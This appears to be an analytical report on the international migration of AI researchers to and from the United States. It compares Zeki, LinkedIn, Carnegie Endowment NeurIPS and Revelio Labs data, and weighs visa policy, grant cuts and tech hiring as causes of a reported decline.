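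Stanford HAI prints no values for earlier years, but the scales of its charts give a rough range. Both editions plot the American line on a scale from −1 to 1 and use separate scales for countries with larger swings, so the American figure has probably stayed near or inside that range since 2019. If it had dropped by 92% since 2022, as Zeki's net flow did, it would have been about 15 in 2022, far above the top of the chart. LinkedIn's migration data begin in 2019, so they can't be used to test the comparison with 2017.

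LinkedIn and Zeki measure very different groups. If the United States had 200 million LinkedIn members, a round number for illustration, a score of 1.22 per 10,000 members would mean a net gain of 24,400 people in a year, while Zeki's gain of 26 people a month comes to 312. The gains also differ relative to the size of each group. About 88 in every 10,000 American LinkedIn members count as AI talent, so a net gain of 1.22 per 10,000 members adds about 1.4% to LinkedIn's group, ten times the 0.14% that migration added to Zeki's.

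LinkedIn also counts foreign students who already qualify as AI talent as soon as they change their location, whereas Zeki may miss them.

The rise from 1.07 to 1.22 may not reflect more migration, though. The number of people who count as AI talent keeps growing as LinkedIn members add AI skills to their profiles, and some of the people newly counted will happen to be migrants. Between the two editions, the share of American men on LinkedIn who count as AI talent rose from 0.99% to 1.12%, and the share of women from 0.51% to 0.59%. Those increases of 13% and 16% are about the same as the increase in net migration, so the net gain was flat relative to the size of the American AI workforce on LinkedIn.

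### Two charts that disagree

The figure of 1.22 comes from a bar chart of the top 15 countries in 2025. On the next page, Stanford HAI plots the same measure as lines from 2021 to 2025 and prints the last value for each country. The two charts have the same source and unit, so these values should match the bars, but they don't.

| | 2024 | 2025, bar chart | 2025, line chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 8.92 | 5.23 | 7.76 |
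| United Arab Emirates | 4.13 | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| United States | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Canada | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| Germany | 2.13 | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| Cyprus | 4.67 | 0.62 | 2.93 |
| Ireland | 2.17 | Not in the top 15 | 2.48 |

The differences are too large to be explained by rounding. A different denominator applied to every country cannot explain them either, because the bar chart's values are higher for some countries and lower for others. Neither column is a copy of the 2024 data. The mismatch is new, since the two versions of the chart agreed for all fifteen countries in the 2025 edition.

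Stanford HAI doesn't explain why the two charts differ. One may cover the whole year and the other only its last months, or LinkedIn may have supplied the data twice and revised them in between.

The line chart looks slightly more believable because it implies smaller changes from the year before. If the bar chart is right, Ireland fell from 2.17 to below 0.17 in a year, and Cyprus lost most of its net gain. But Stanford HAI's text uses the bar chart's figure, describing the United States as a net importer at 1.2 per 10,000. The appendix gives a third figure for the United States, 1.07, which is probably left over from the previous edition.

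Net migration to the United States rose by 14% on one chart and fell by 14% on the other, and neither change is close to the 80% decline. The two charts differ more for the UAE, whose figure rose by 7% on one and by 58% on the other.

The line chart also includes India, where much of the change in Zeki's American figure probably originates. India's net loss on LinkedIn shrank from 1.55 per 10,000 members in 2024 to 1.28 in 2025. This fits the direction of Zeki's data, but the drop is only 17%. The Indian figure is also less reliable than the American one. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI policy site, normally requires LinkedIn to cover at least 40% of a country's workforce but makes an exception for India because of its economic importance.

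### Where conference authors work

The most detailed alternative is the September 2026 study by the Carnegie Endowment's China center. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Unlike Zeki and LinkedIn, it includes people working in mainland China.

The study continues the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo produced from NeurIPS papers of 2019 and 2022 before closing in 2025. For the new edition, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers accepted in 2025. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of Ma's Washington Post article, gives the exact number as 10,280. MacroPolo's sample for 2022 was much smaller.

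The career histories come from OpenReview, the website where researchers enter their own histories and submit papers to NeurIPS. Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

The study defines a researcher's origin as the country of their undergraduate degree. Someone who grew up in Shanghai but went to college in Ohio counts as American, and an American with an undergraduate degree from Oxford counts as British.

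| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Authors working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-trained authors working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-trained authors working in the United States | about 38% | about 25% |
| All other authors working in the United States | about 53% | about 46% |

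The first two rows use the more exact percentages that The Information published. The last two rows are calculations. KrASIA, a news site covering Asian technology, reported that 38% of top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment found that this share had since risen by four points, which makes it about 42%. Multiplying this share by the American share of all authors, then dividing by the Chinese-trained share of all authors, gives the percentage of Chinese-trained authors who work in the United States.

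So the United States became more dependent on Chinese-trained researchers even as a smaller proportion of them worked there. The proportion of other researchers working there also fell. The Carnegie Endowment found that India's share of top researchers had fallen by two percentage points and that the share of Indian researchers working in the United States had fallen too.

### A net gain that is not a yearly flow

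According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States had "a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025", while China had a net loss of 1,729. This appears to contradict Zeki's figure of 312 for the same year. It also seems odd that China had the largest net loss but became the country with the most researchers.

Calculating the numbers from the sample resolves both puzzles. About 34.2% of the 10,280 authors (3,516 people) worked in the United States, and about 13% (1,336) earned their first degree there. The difference is 2,180, which matches 2,145 to within rounding of the percentages. The same calculation for China gives a loss of 1,686, close to the published 1,729.

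The "net gain" is the number of authors who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there, so it includes moves made at any point since that degree. A professor who came from Beijing for a doctorate in 1998 adds one to the American gain, just as a student who arrived last year does. The figure would have been almost as high if nobody had moved to the United States in 2025.

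The Carnegie Endowment's comparison of flows between the United States and China also measures where researchers have ended up, not how many moved in a particular year. Its sample has 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022.

The study also found that 89% of authors with an American first degree work in the United States. This retention rate is unrelated to the 89% in the AI Index headline. South Korea retained 77%, China 69% and Europe 60%.

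### How much comes from the growth of Chinese research?

Every percentage in the Carnegie study is a share of the authors at NeurIPS, a conference that keeps growing. Although the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, the number of authors in the United States rose if the total grew by more than 36% (46.4 ÷ 34.2 = 1.36). NeurIPS has almost certainly grown by more than that since 2022. If the total doubled, the number in the United States rose by 47% and the number in China tripled.

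The American share of authors fell twelve points between 2022 and 2025, to 34%, and the larger number of Chinese-trained authors accounts for less than two of those points. In 2022, about 38% of Chinese-trained authors and 53% of the others worked in the United States. If those rates had still applied in 2025, the American share would have been about 45%, even with more authors starting out in China. The change in backgrounds had little effect because so many Chinese-trained authors went to the United States in 2022.

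Most of the fall therefore comes from the higher proportion of Chinese-trained authors who work in China. But that proportion can also rise without anyone changing their mind about emigrating. Here is an invented example:

| Chinese-trained authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 570 | 1,049 |
| Working in the United States | 380 | 380 |
| Working elsewhere | 50 | 91 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,520 |
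| Share working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Share working in the United States | 38% | 25% |

The percentages match the real ones, but the number of Chinese-trained authors in the United States is the same in both years. The only change is that more people outside the United States, mostly in China, are getting papers into NeurIPS. Some may be graduates who would once have moved to the United States. Others may be professors in China who never planned to leave and have only recently started submitting to the conference. The published shares combine the two groups, but only the first represents a loss of migration to the United States.

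Researchers at an American company that stops publishing disappear from the sample even if they haven't moved. Google was the top institution in the 2022 study, but Peking University had replaced it by 2025. Peking University's research may have become stronger, but Google may also have kept more of its own research secret.

NeurIPS authors are a good sample of people who publish AI research, but a less reliable guide to who builds the leading models. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, whereas roughly 42% of American-based NeurIPS authors had their first degree from one. It also cites a leaked list on which half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China.

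### A second sample of the same conference

The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. It found that 51% of the researchers had started their higher education in China, up from 29% in 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* described this as the share who "began their careers" in China, which is misleading because the figure is about degrees, not jobs.

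The two studies' results point in the same direction, but the Carnegie Endowment's 57% is six points higher. The gap seems too large to be chance with samples of this size. One possible cause is that Ma and Yang used researchers with complete career histories on OpenReview. If Chinese-trained researchers fill in their profiles more fully than others, they would be overrepresented in the sample.

If the Chinese-trained share is 51% and each group's choice of workplace is as the Carnegie Endowment found it, about 36% or 37% of authors work in China and between 35% and 36% in the United States. China's lead over the United States, the finding that made the news, would then shrink from more than six points to about one. The American share would still be at least ten points below its 2022 level of 46%.

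### People who were already in the United States

Unlike these sources, an earlier Carnegie Endowment study, published in December 2025, followed the same people over time to find out whether Chinese researchers in the United States were going home. It took MacroPolo's sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and looked up where they were working in 2025.

KrASIA reported that of 100 Chinese researchers at American organizations in 2019, 87 were still in the United States six years later. Ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere, a loss of about 2% a year. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who did the research, called the result "honestly quite surprising".

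Because the sample has only 100 people, the true retention rate could be several points higher or lower, but a mass departure before 2025 is very unlikely. The result is consistent with Zeki's data, since arrivals and departures can both be low. The sample can't show whether arrivals fell, because everyone in it had reached the United States by 2019.

### A wider workforce

The last dataset covers far more people. For *Talent in, Talent out*, a 2026 brief for the European think tank interface, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni studied more than 1.6 million AI professionals between April 2024 and September 2025. Their data come from Revelio Labs, which collects public professional profiles. The brief leaves out people working in China, where few researchers use the websites that Revelio Labs depends on. Like the Carnegie Endowment, it uses a person's first degree as a proxy for origin, on the grounds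 that only 8% of bachelor's students in OECD countries are studying abroad.

Another analysis found that, for the first time in years, more AI talent was moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction. This is the closest thing to independent support for the decline in Zeki's data. But it covers only one route, and the United States can lose people to Europe while gaining more from India.

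Pal and colleagues also reported that, among American workers who changed jobs, the share taking a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. This share can double without any increase in the number of people leaving. For example, if 30 of 1,000 job changers go abroad, the share is 3%. If a weak job market then cuts the number of job changers to 500 and 30 still go abroad, the share rises to 6%.

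Their figures on Chinese-trained workers are harder to accept. They put the share of the American AI workforce with a first degree from China at 10.6% one year and 7.7% the next. If none of these workers left, the workforce would have had to grow by 38% for their share to fall that far. If the workforce did not grow, more than a quarter of the Chinese-trained workers would have had to leave in a year. By comparison, only 13 of the 100 researchers tracked by the Carnegie Endowment left in six years.

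The Chinese-trained share also fell by almost the same proportion in very different countries: 27% in the United States, 27% in France (from 6.2% to 4.5%) and 29% in Singapore (from 15.3% to 10.8%). The more likely explanation seems to be a change in how well Revelio Labs finds or classifies Chinese graduates, which would produce this pattern. A general return to China could also produce it, and Pal and colleagues suggest that Beijing's efforts to attract researchers back are working.

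### Comparing the measures

| Source | People | Measure | Period | China | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeki, in the AI Index | Top AI authors and inventors | Net flow over 12 months | 2017 to 2025 | Left out | Down 89%, still positive |
| LinkedIn, in the AI Index | Members with AI skills or jobs | Net migration per 10,000 members | 2024 to 2025 | No figure for the mainland | Up or down 14%, still positive |
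| Carnegie Endowment, 2026 | NeurIPS authors | Share of authors by workplace | 2022 to 2025 | Included | Down from 46% to 34% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2026 | NeurIPS authors | Workplace compared with first degree | Whole careers up to 2025 | Included | Net gain of 2,145 |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | 100 Chinese researchers in the United States | Later workplace | 2019 to 2025 | Returns included | 87 stayed |
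| Pal and colleagues | AI professionals | Moves to and from Europe | April 2024 to September 2025 | Home workforce left out | More leaving for Europe than arriving |

Several of the apparent contradictions come from differing definitions. Zeki's American net gain of 312 covers one year, while the Carnegie Endowment's 2,145 covers entire careers. The Carnegie Endowment's falling share is also compatible with Zeki's large count of American researchers, because Zeki leaves out China.

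The size of the Chinese lead also depends on who counts as a researcher. Digital Science, a company that analyzes research publications, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That is almost four to one, compared with 1.2 to one in the Carnegie Endowment's count of NeurIPS authors. Zeki's American total is about sixteen times Digital Science's, so these counts are not interchangeable.

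The disagreement between Zeki and LinkedIn about 2025 is harder to dismiss. They measure different people, so top researchers might have stopped coming while data scientists and machine learning engineers kept arriving. But many people in both groups depend on the same visas and employers, so a barrier that cut the net flow of researchers by 80% would probably have affected the wider group too. LinkedIn also records a move as soon as a member changes their location, while Zeki has to find it later on the open web. LinkedIn's steady figure therefore adds to the suspicion that Zeki's 2025 data are missing moves.

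The sources also disagree about whether the share of Chinese-trained people in American AI is rising or falling. The Carnegie Endowment found a rise of four points over three years, while Pal and colleagues found a fall of about three points in one year. Both could be right if Chinese graduates were leaving ordinary software jobs but not research. The Carnegie Endowment's result is the safer guide to the trend among researchers, because the falls in the Revelio Labs data are suspiciously uniform.

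Ma and Yang could test Zeki's figure directly if the OpenReview histories include the dates of each job and degree. They could then count how many of their 10,280 authors arrived in and left the United States each year, including those who came from China and those who came as students.

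## Why might fewer AI researchers be moving to the United States?

A hiring slowdown at large technology companies fits the timing of the decline better than immigration rules or research cuts do, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. About two thirds of the fall in net flow from its 2022 peak came before 2025, so Donald Trump's second administration can't have started the decline. The administration's visa measures and research cuts may have contributed to the drop in 2025, and they will probably affect arrivals over the next few years more than they affected the AI Index figures.

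The AI Index doesn't test any explanation for the decline. Stanford HAI only describes the flows as "relevant in the context of" other factors, including immigration policy, investment and employment. According to Tech.co, Zeki's 2025 report attributed the decline to cuts to federal science funding, weaker hiring by big corporations and a turn toward "homegrown sovereign AI" in other countries. The causes Tech.co lists from the report do not include immigration policy.

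### The route to an American research job

Many foreign researchers first come to the United States as students, usually on an F-1 visa. After graduating, they can work under a program called Optional Practical Training (OPT). It lasts up to one year, and graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can add 24 months, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Status of International Graduate Students in the United States* (2026).

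A longer stay normally requires an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. An employer has to apply for it, and it lasts up to three years and can usually be renewed once. The government issues 65,000 a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Employers usually want more visas than are available, so the government holds a lottery in March for jobs that start in October. Universities and nonprofit research institutes can hire outside the limit, so a new PhD could lose a job at Google because of the lottery but wouldn't have to enter it to work at Stanford.

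The last step is permanent residence, or a green card. American law generally limits people born in any one country to 7% of employment-based green cards each year. Because so many Indians apply, they often wait more than a decade.

Someone who comes from India for a two-year master's degree could spend three years on OPT and six on an H-1B. Eleven years after arriving, they might still be waiting for a green card, and in the meantime their right to stay would depend on having an employer.

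These obstacles probably keep some researchers away every year. But the H-1B limits and the green card rule are much older than the decline, and net flow rose to its 2022 peak while they were in place. A growing green card queue might discourage more people each year, but it probably wouldn't cause a sudden reversal.

### What has changed since 2020

| Measure | Introduced | Status in late 2026 |
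|---|---|---|
| Ban on some Chinese graduate students and researchers | June 2020 | No end date |
| Travel bans and closer vetting of student visa applicants | 2025 | Colleges still blamed visas and travel restrictions for falling enrollment |
| $100,000 payment for new H-1B visas | September 2025 | A judge voided it in June 2026, and the government has proposed a replacement |
| Four-year limit on student stays | July 2026 | A judge struck it down in November, before it had taken effect |
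| $100,000 fee for OPT | Proposed in summer 2026 | Still a proposal in August |

A 2020 US visa ban covers Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which aims to put civilian technology to military use. President Biden left the ban in place. In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment said more Chinese researchers were probably staying in China because of tighter visa restrictions, citing this ban, and because China's AI industry had more jobs for them.

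In 2025 the administration made student visas harder to get and riskier to hold. NTD's *Fewer International Students Enrolling at US Colleges and Universities* lists social media vetting, travel bans, a pause in visa appointments and deportation orders for students who had violated the terms of their visas. Axios' *International student enrollment dips in U.S., report says* (2025) reports that some students abruptly lost their visas and that immigration agents arrested and detained others over political speech.

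Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B payment by proclamation in September 2025. The following June, Judge Leo Sorokin voided it in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He held that it violated the separation of powers and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules (Thyagarajan, *Here is why US Court struck down President Donald Trump's $100,000 H-1B*, 2026). In July, an appeals court refused to restore the payment while the case continued, because the administration had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority to impose it (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026).

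The administration is still pursuing the H-1B fee. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a regulation that would charge $103,265 instead, and it took public comments until 24 September, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). A regulation could fix the procedural problem, but it might still fail if the courts decide that only Congress can impose such a charge. Trump also extended his original order in September while the litigation continued (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, 2026).

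The four-year limit would have replaced a policy called "duration of status", which lets students and visiting scholars stay for as long as their program lasts. DHS proposed the change in August 2025 and adopted a very similar final version in July 2026, according to CUPA-HR (2026), an association for university human resources staff. Many doctorates take longer than four years, so students in them would have had to apply for more time before finishing. A judge blocked the rule one day before it was due to take effect, according to The Irish Times' *Judge blocks Trump limits on how long foreign students and journalists can* (2026). By 18 November a federal judge had vacated it, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026).

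### How much could these measures have changed Zeki's figures?

Most of the measures could have had very little effect on the 89% figure, whatever they did to immigration as a whole.

The ban on some Chinese researchers doesn't seem to explain the reported decline. Net flow rose for two years after the ban began, and the Zeki data behind the reported decline apparently leave out moves between China and the United States. The ban could help explain why a smaller share of Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS now work in America.

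The 2025 travel bans have the same problem as an explanation, because they cover none of the 21 countries in Zeki's data. An Iranian computer scientist would not appear in the data whether or not the bans kept them out of California.

Student visa measures also explain the decline poorly, because Zeki may never count people who come as students as arrivals. Even if it does count them, someone who began a doctorate in 2025 is unlikely to have published enough to be on the list.

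The H-1B payment came too late to explain much of the decline. If net flow had stayed at its 2024 level of about 130 people a month through September 2025, the United States would have had to lose a net 286 researchers a month from October to December to bring the year's average down to 26. The proclamation also covered only petitions filed after it, and most employers whose new H-1B workers started that October had already filed theirs. The government exempted most people already in the country who were switching from another visa, such as graduates on OPT.

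The new policies may still have discouraged people they didn't directly affect. A researcher abroad who read about students being detained in spring 2025 might have turned down an American job even if she could have got a visa. This could explain some of the drop in the last year, but Zeki's data can't show how much. LinkedIn's figures suggest the effect was not large across the wider AI workforce, since net migration of AI workers to the United States hardly changed that year.

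Stricter rules can also reduce departures. An Indian engineer in Seattle who would like to spend two years in London may stay if he doubts he could get back in. Stanford HAI found that both arrivals and departures were declining, and this fear may partly explain the fall in departures. If so, it keeps American net flow higher than it would otherwise be.

### The arguments over the restrictions

The government defends the measures mainly as ways to protect national security, prevent fraud and protect American jobs. The 2020 proclamation argued that Beijing was using some graduate students to acquire sensitive technology for its military. DHS said the four-year limit would guard against fraud and threats to national security. According to Immigration USA's *Fixed Admission Periods for Student Visas*, DHS was concerned about "forever students", who remain in the country for years without periodic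 vetting. The H-1B proclamation argued that employers had used the program to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers.

The argument about cheap labor doesn't apply very well to leading AI researchers, whose employers compete to pay them more. But a defender of the H-1B payment could reply that it would hardly affect these researchers. Spread over a three-year visa, $100,000 is about $33,000 a year, which would add 8% to the cost of an engineer who earns $400,000. If the payment drove employers of lower-paid workers out of the lottery, a leading AI company would have a better chance of getting the person it wanted.

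The same charge would add 48% to the cost of a postdoctoral researcher who earns $70,000. Universities could rarely afford that, and many startups couldn't either. The charge would therefore favor rich companies over the universities and startups where many researchers begin their careers.

Critics say the restrictions harm the country they are meant to protect. The Council of Graduate Schools argues that losing foreign graduates could slow scientific progress and hurt the economy. Its members have a stake in the issue because they depend on these students for tuition and research. The libertarian Cato Institute generally favors more immigration. Its commentary *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, by Anderson (2026), described the September 2026 measures as further restrictions on businesses that want to hire skilled foreigners.

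Neither side's case depends on the 89% figure. The security argument could be right even if the United States lost some good researchers because of the restrictions. Very little of the harm critics describe may have appeared by 2025, but they could still be right about it.

### Foreign student numbers

International student numbers are an early sign of how many foreign researchers the United States will have in a few years. The Institute of International Education (IIE) counts international students in its annual Open Doors survey. The table combines Open Doors' *2025 Fast Facts* (2025) with newer results from Childs's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026). The computing figure for 2021/22 comes from Erudera's *Over 200,000 International Students Studied Math & Computer Science in US* (2023).

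| Academic year | New students | Graduate students | On OPT | Math and computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 145,528 | 329,272 | 203,885 | |
| 2021/22 | 261,961 | 385,097 | 184,759 | 200,301 |
| 2022/23 | 298,523 | 467,027 | 198,793 | |
| 2023/24 | 298,705 | 502,291 | 242,782 | 280,922 |
| 2024/25 | 277,118 | 488,481 | 294,253 | 305,377 |
| 2025/26 | 228,123 | 423,078 | 335,785 | 286,168 |

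The number of foreign students in math and computer science rose by 40% between 2021/22 and 2023/24, while Zeki's net flow was falling steeply. The last column includes people on OPT, and most of those it counts will never become top AI authors. Even so, visa rules seem unlikely to have driven researchers away while so many more students were getting in.

New international student enrollment first fell in autumn 2024, before Trump returned to office. It fell only 7% that year, then 18% the next. A preliminary survey for autumn 2026 found a further 15% decline, according to UPI's *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). That figure is probably about right, since the previous year's preliminary survey found a 17% drop, close to the final 18%. If so, about 194,000 new students arrived in autumn 2026, 35% fewer than in 2023/24.

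Enrollment figures for autumn 2025 may understate the effect of the new policies. The Association of American Universities pointed out that the administration announced many of these policies after universities had finished admissions for that year. Students who started in 2026 were the first to both apply and enroll under them.

The losses have mostly been among master's students, whose number fell by 22% in 2025/26, while the number of doctoral students rose by 3%. This is reassuring for AI research, because doctoral students are more likely to become researchers. But losing master's students matters too, because about a third of the American researchers on Zeki's list have a master's as their highest degree.

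The total number of doctoral students is also slow to reflect a decline in new students. Suppose a university has five classes of 100 doctoral students each. If one class leaves and only 80 students enter, the total falls by 4%, to 480, even though the entering class is 20% smaller. The total can even grow while the entering class shrinks, if the class that left was smaller still.

OPT hides the decline in a similar way. The number of people on OPT rose by 14% in 2025/26 because many students who had arrived a few years earlier were graduating. The change was especially sharp among Indians, with 34% fewer graduate students and 27% more people on OPT. Once these workers finish their training, there will be fewer graduates to replace them. UPI reports that the number of people on OPT had already fallen by 6% this autumn, and the number of graduate students by another 15%.

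India matters most for Zeki's figures because much of the rise and fall in American net flow came from there. But the 34% drop in Indian graduate students happened too late to cause a decline that started in 2022. It will affect the supply of researchers later, when the missing students would have graduated.

### Why students stay away, according to colleges

The largest surveys on the reasons put the question to colleges, not to students or researchers. In autumn 2025, 96% of colleges with fewer new foreign students blamed concerns about visa applications and 68% blamed travel restrictions, according to Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US*. A year later, UPI reported these reasons from colleges whose foreign enrollment had declined:

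| Reason | Share of colleges that cited it |
|---|---|
| Visa application process | 88% |
| Travel restrictions | 70% |
| Students enrolling in other countries | 60% |
| Cost | 45% |

Colleges could give more than one reason, and the percentages don't show how many students each reason kept away. A university that lost two students to visa delays and two hundred to high tuition could have cited both. "Enrolling in other countries" also describes what students did more than why they did it, since a student who can't get an American visa may well go to Canada.

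In the Council of Graduate Schools' 2026 survey, about 83% of institutions reported that admitted students had waited longer for visas, and about 74% reported that these students were worried about their visa status or deportation. Current students were just as worried, and 60% of institutions had heard concerns from them about losing Optional Practical Training (OPT). In addition, 43% of institutions reported that students had often declined offers because of funding.

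Ted Mitchell, president of the American Council on Education, was especially concerned about graduate students who leave partway through their degrees. He described their reasoning to The New York Times as "the risk is too high. I'm not going back." This is one university lobbyist's account of what students think, but a count of new students would not include such departures.

None of these surveys covers experienced AI researchers, who make different choices from students. A 35-year-old with a doctorate and a job offer from Google worries less about tuition and more about a green card or a spouse's right to work. A better survey would ask people who had received American job offers why they did or didn't move. Surveying only foreigners who already work in the United States would leave out everyone the rules had kept away.

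### Research money

Federal grants pay for much of the research at American universities, including the salaries of many doctoral students and postdocs. When a professor loses a grant, the university may be unable to pay the foreign researcher she planned to hire, even if that person can easily get a visa. The main sources for AI researchers are the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds computer science, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. The NIH matter to AI because healthcare and bioinformatics is one of the most common specialties on Zeki's list.

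Quinn cites Zeki's estimate that more than 115,000 people working in AI had benefited from NSF or NIH funding. That would be about one in seven of the 800,000 people then on Zeki's list. The estimate includes anyone who had ever received support, so it doesn't show how many depended on that funding in 2025.

Tech.co points to budget cuts at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in February 2025, and the Council of Graduate Schools reports that the government froze or terminated university research grants that year. The administration then proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 56% and the NIH's by about 40% for 2026. Congress instead passed budgets in early 2026 that reduced the NSF's funding by a few percent and slightly increased the NIH's.

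The proposed cuts can't explain the decline because Congress didn't adopt them. Even if it had, the federal budget year starts in October, so they would have covered only the last three months of 2025. The frozen and canceled grants are a more plausible cause because they took money away immediately, and the threat of deeper cuts may have made universities reluctant to hire. But Zeki's chart shows the decline starting in late 2022, so the February 2025 cuts could only have made it worse. Zeki published its explanation in April 2025, less than three months after those cuts, so its warning that they would keep researchers away was mostly a prediction.

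Universities do seem to have fewer places. According to the Council of Graduate Schools, graduate schools received fewer foreign applications for autumn 2026 and made fewer offers to foreign applicants. Some of the decline in students may therefore be due to tighter university budgets rather than less interest in coming. But the reduction was smaller for doctoral programs than for master's programs. If lost grants were the main reason, one would expect it to be larger, because doctoral programs depend more on research grants.

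Research cuts also do little to explain what happened in industry, where companies hardly lacked money to recruit researchers.

### Technology hiring after 2022

Weaker corporate hiring, the other American cause Zeki named, began early enough that it could have contributed to the decline. The fifteen leading American AI companies hired more than 3,000 software engineers a month in 2020, according to Zeki data reported by Quinn. Hiring gave way to layoffs after 2023 and recovered only slightly in 2025.

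A hiring freeze at a few companies could make a large difference to a net flow figure as small as Zeki's. If one in ten of those 3,000 engineers had come from abroad, these companies alone would have brought in 300 people a month, close to the peak net flow of 325 for the entire country. The one-in-ten share is hypothetical, and most software engineers are not top AI authors.

A weak job market also affects foreigners more than Americans because foreigners' right to stay depends on their work. Someone on an H-1B who loses their job generally has 60 days to find a new employer, change to another visa or leave. Immigration rules and weak hiring can therefore cause a departure together, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them.

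Hiring was very high in 2020, but net flow peaked two years later. The visa system could account for much of that gap. A company that offered a job to an engineer in India in July 2020 could not enter her in the H-1B lottery until March 2021, and she could not start until that October. In Zeki's 12-month rolling average, her move would still count in September 2022. The pandemic also closed consulates, and the first Trump administration suspended entry on new H-1B visas from June 2020 until the end of March 2021.

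The same delay would help explain the fall in 2025. Companies that stopped recruiting abroad in 2023 would have had fewer H-1B workers arriving in October 2024, which would have lowered the average well into 2025. But an explanation that allows any delay from zero to two years can fit almost any pattern, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

Another reason to doubt the hiring explanation is that Zeki's hiring figures describe software engineers in general, while demand for leading AI researchers grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A company could lay off thousands of programmers and still compete fiercely for a few hundred researchers. The explanation works only if many of the people on Zeki's list were closer to ordinary engineers than to leading researchers, which is possible because the list is so broad.

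Hiring improved slightly in 2025, but net flow fell by 80%. Delayed effects from 2023 and 2024 might explain the fall, but so might visa policy, lost grants or moves that Zeki had not yet recorded.

### Dividing the decline by date

Monthly net flow fell by about 299 people between 2022 and 2025. The decline can be split into three parts of similar size, using the 2017 level as a rough guide to the pre-pandemic norm.

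| Part of the decline | Fall in monthly net flow | Share of the total | Explanations that fit the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2022 peak to the 2017 level | 89 | 30% | End of a pandemic catch-up, weaker hiring |
| From the 2017 level to the 2024 level | 106 | 35% | Weaker hiring, opportunities abroad |
| From the 2024 level to the 2025 level | 104 | 35% | Visa measures, lost grants, delayed effects of weaker hiring, missing data |

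The 2022 peak may have been unusually high because people who couldn't move during the pandemic came later. New international student enrollment followed a similar pattern, falling by 46% in 2020/21 and then rising to about 12% above its pre-pandemic level by 2022/23. If researchers did the same, some of the later fall was a return to normal. But the 2017 level may not be the right baseline, since the AI field has grown enormously since then and one might have expected more people to come each year.

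Net flow fell below its 2017 level before 2025, while Biden was president, so that part of the decline is hard to attribute to Trump's policies. It is also doubtful that a friendlier visa policy would bring net flow back to its peak, because reversing every measure since January 2025 would address, at most, about a third of the decline.

Zeki could help distinguish between these explanations by reporting American net flow separately for universities and companies. If lost research grants caused the drop in 2025, net flow should have fallen mainly at universities. A hiring slump would have affected companies most, while fear of detention or deportation should have kept people away from both. Neither Zeki nor Stanford HAI has published this breakdown for the United States.

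## Where are AI researchers working instead?

Most researchers who would once have moved to the United States now seem to be staying in their own countries, especially India and China. Few have gone to other rich countries. Canada, the most obvious alternative, lost more AI researchers than it gained in 2025, and the ten European countries in Zeki's data had a combined net gain of only 51 that year.

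Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) suggests that talent is "increasingly staying within national or regional systems". The evidence is stronger for the national part of that claim than for the regional part. To show that researchers now prefer their own region, Stanford HAI would have to count moves within a region, such as Berlin to Zurich, separately from moves out of it, such as Berlin to Boston, and it hasn't published such a count.

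### Staying or going elsewhere

An Indian AI researcher who decides against a job in Seattle could take one in London or stay in Bangalore. Either choice lowers the American net gain by one. If she goes to London, Britain gains a researcher and India still loses one, but if she stays, India loses one fewer and no other country gains anyone.

Researchers don't appear to have mostly switched to other destinations. In Zeki's data, India is losing fewer people than before, and countries like Britain are not gaining far more. Seven countries besides the United States had a net gain in 2025, totaling 190 people over twelve months. The annual American net gain fell by almost 3,600 people between 2022 and 2025. If those seven countries had all been breaking even in 2022, their gains would account for about 5% of the American fall. Some of them may have been losing people in 2022, which would make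 their improvement larger, but part of it would then come from fewer researchers leaving.

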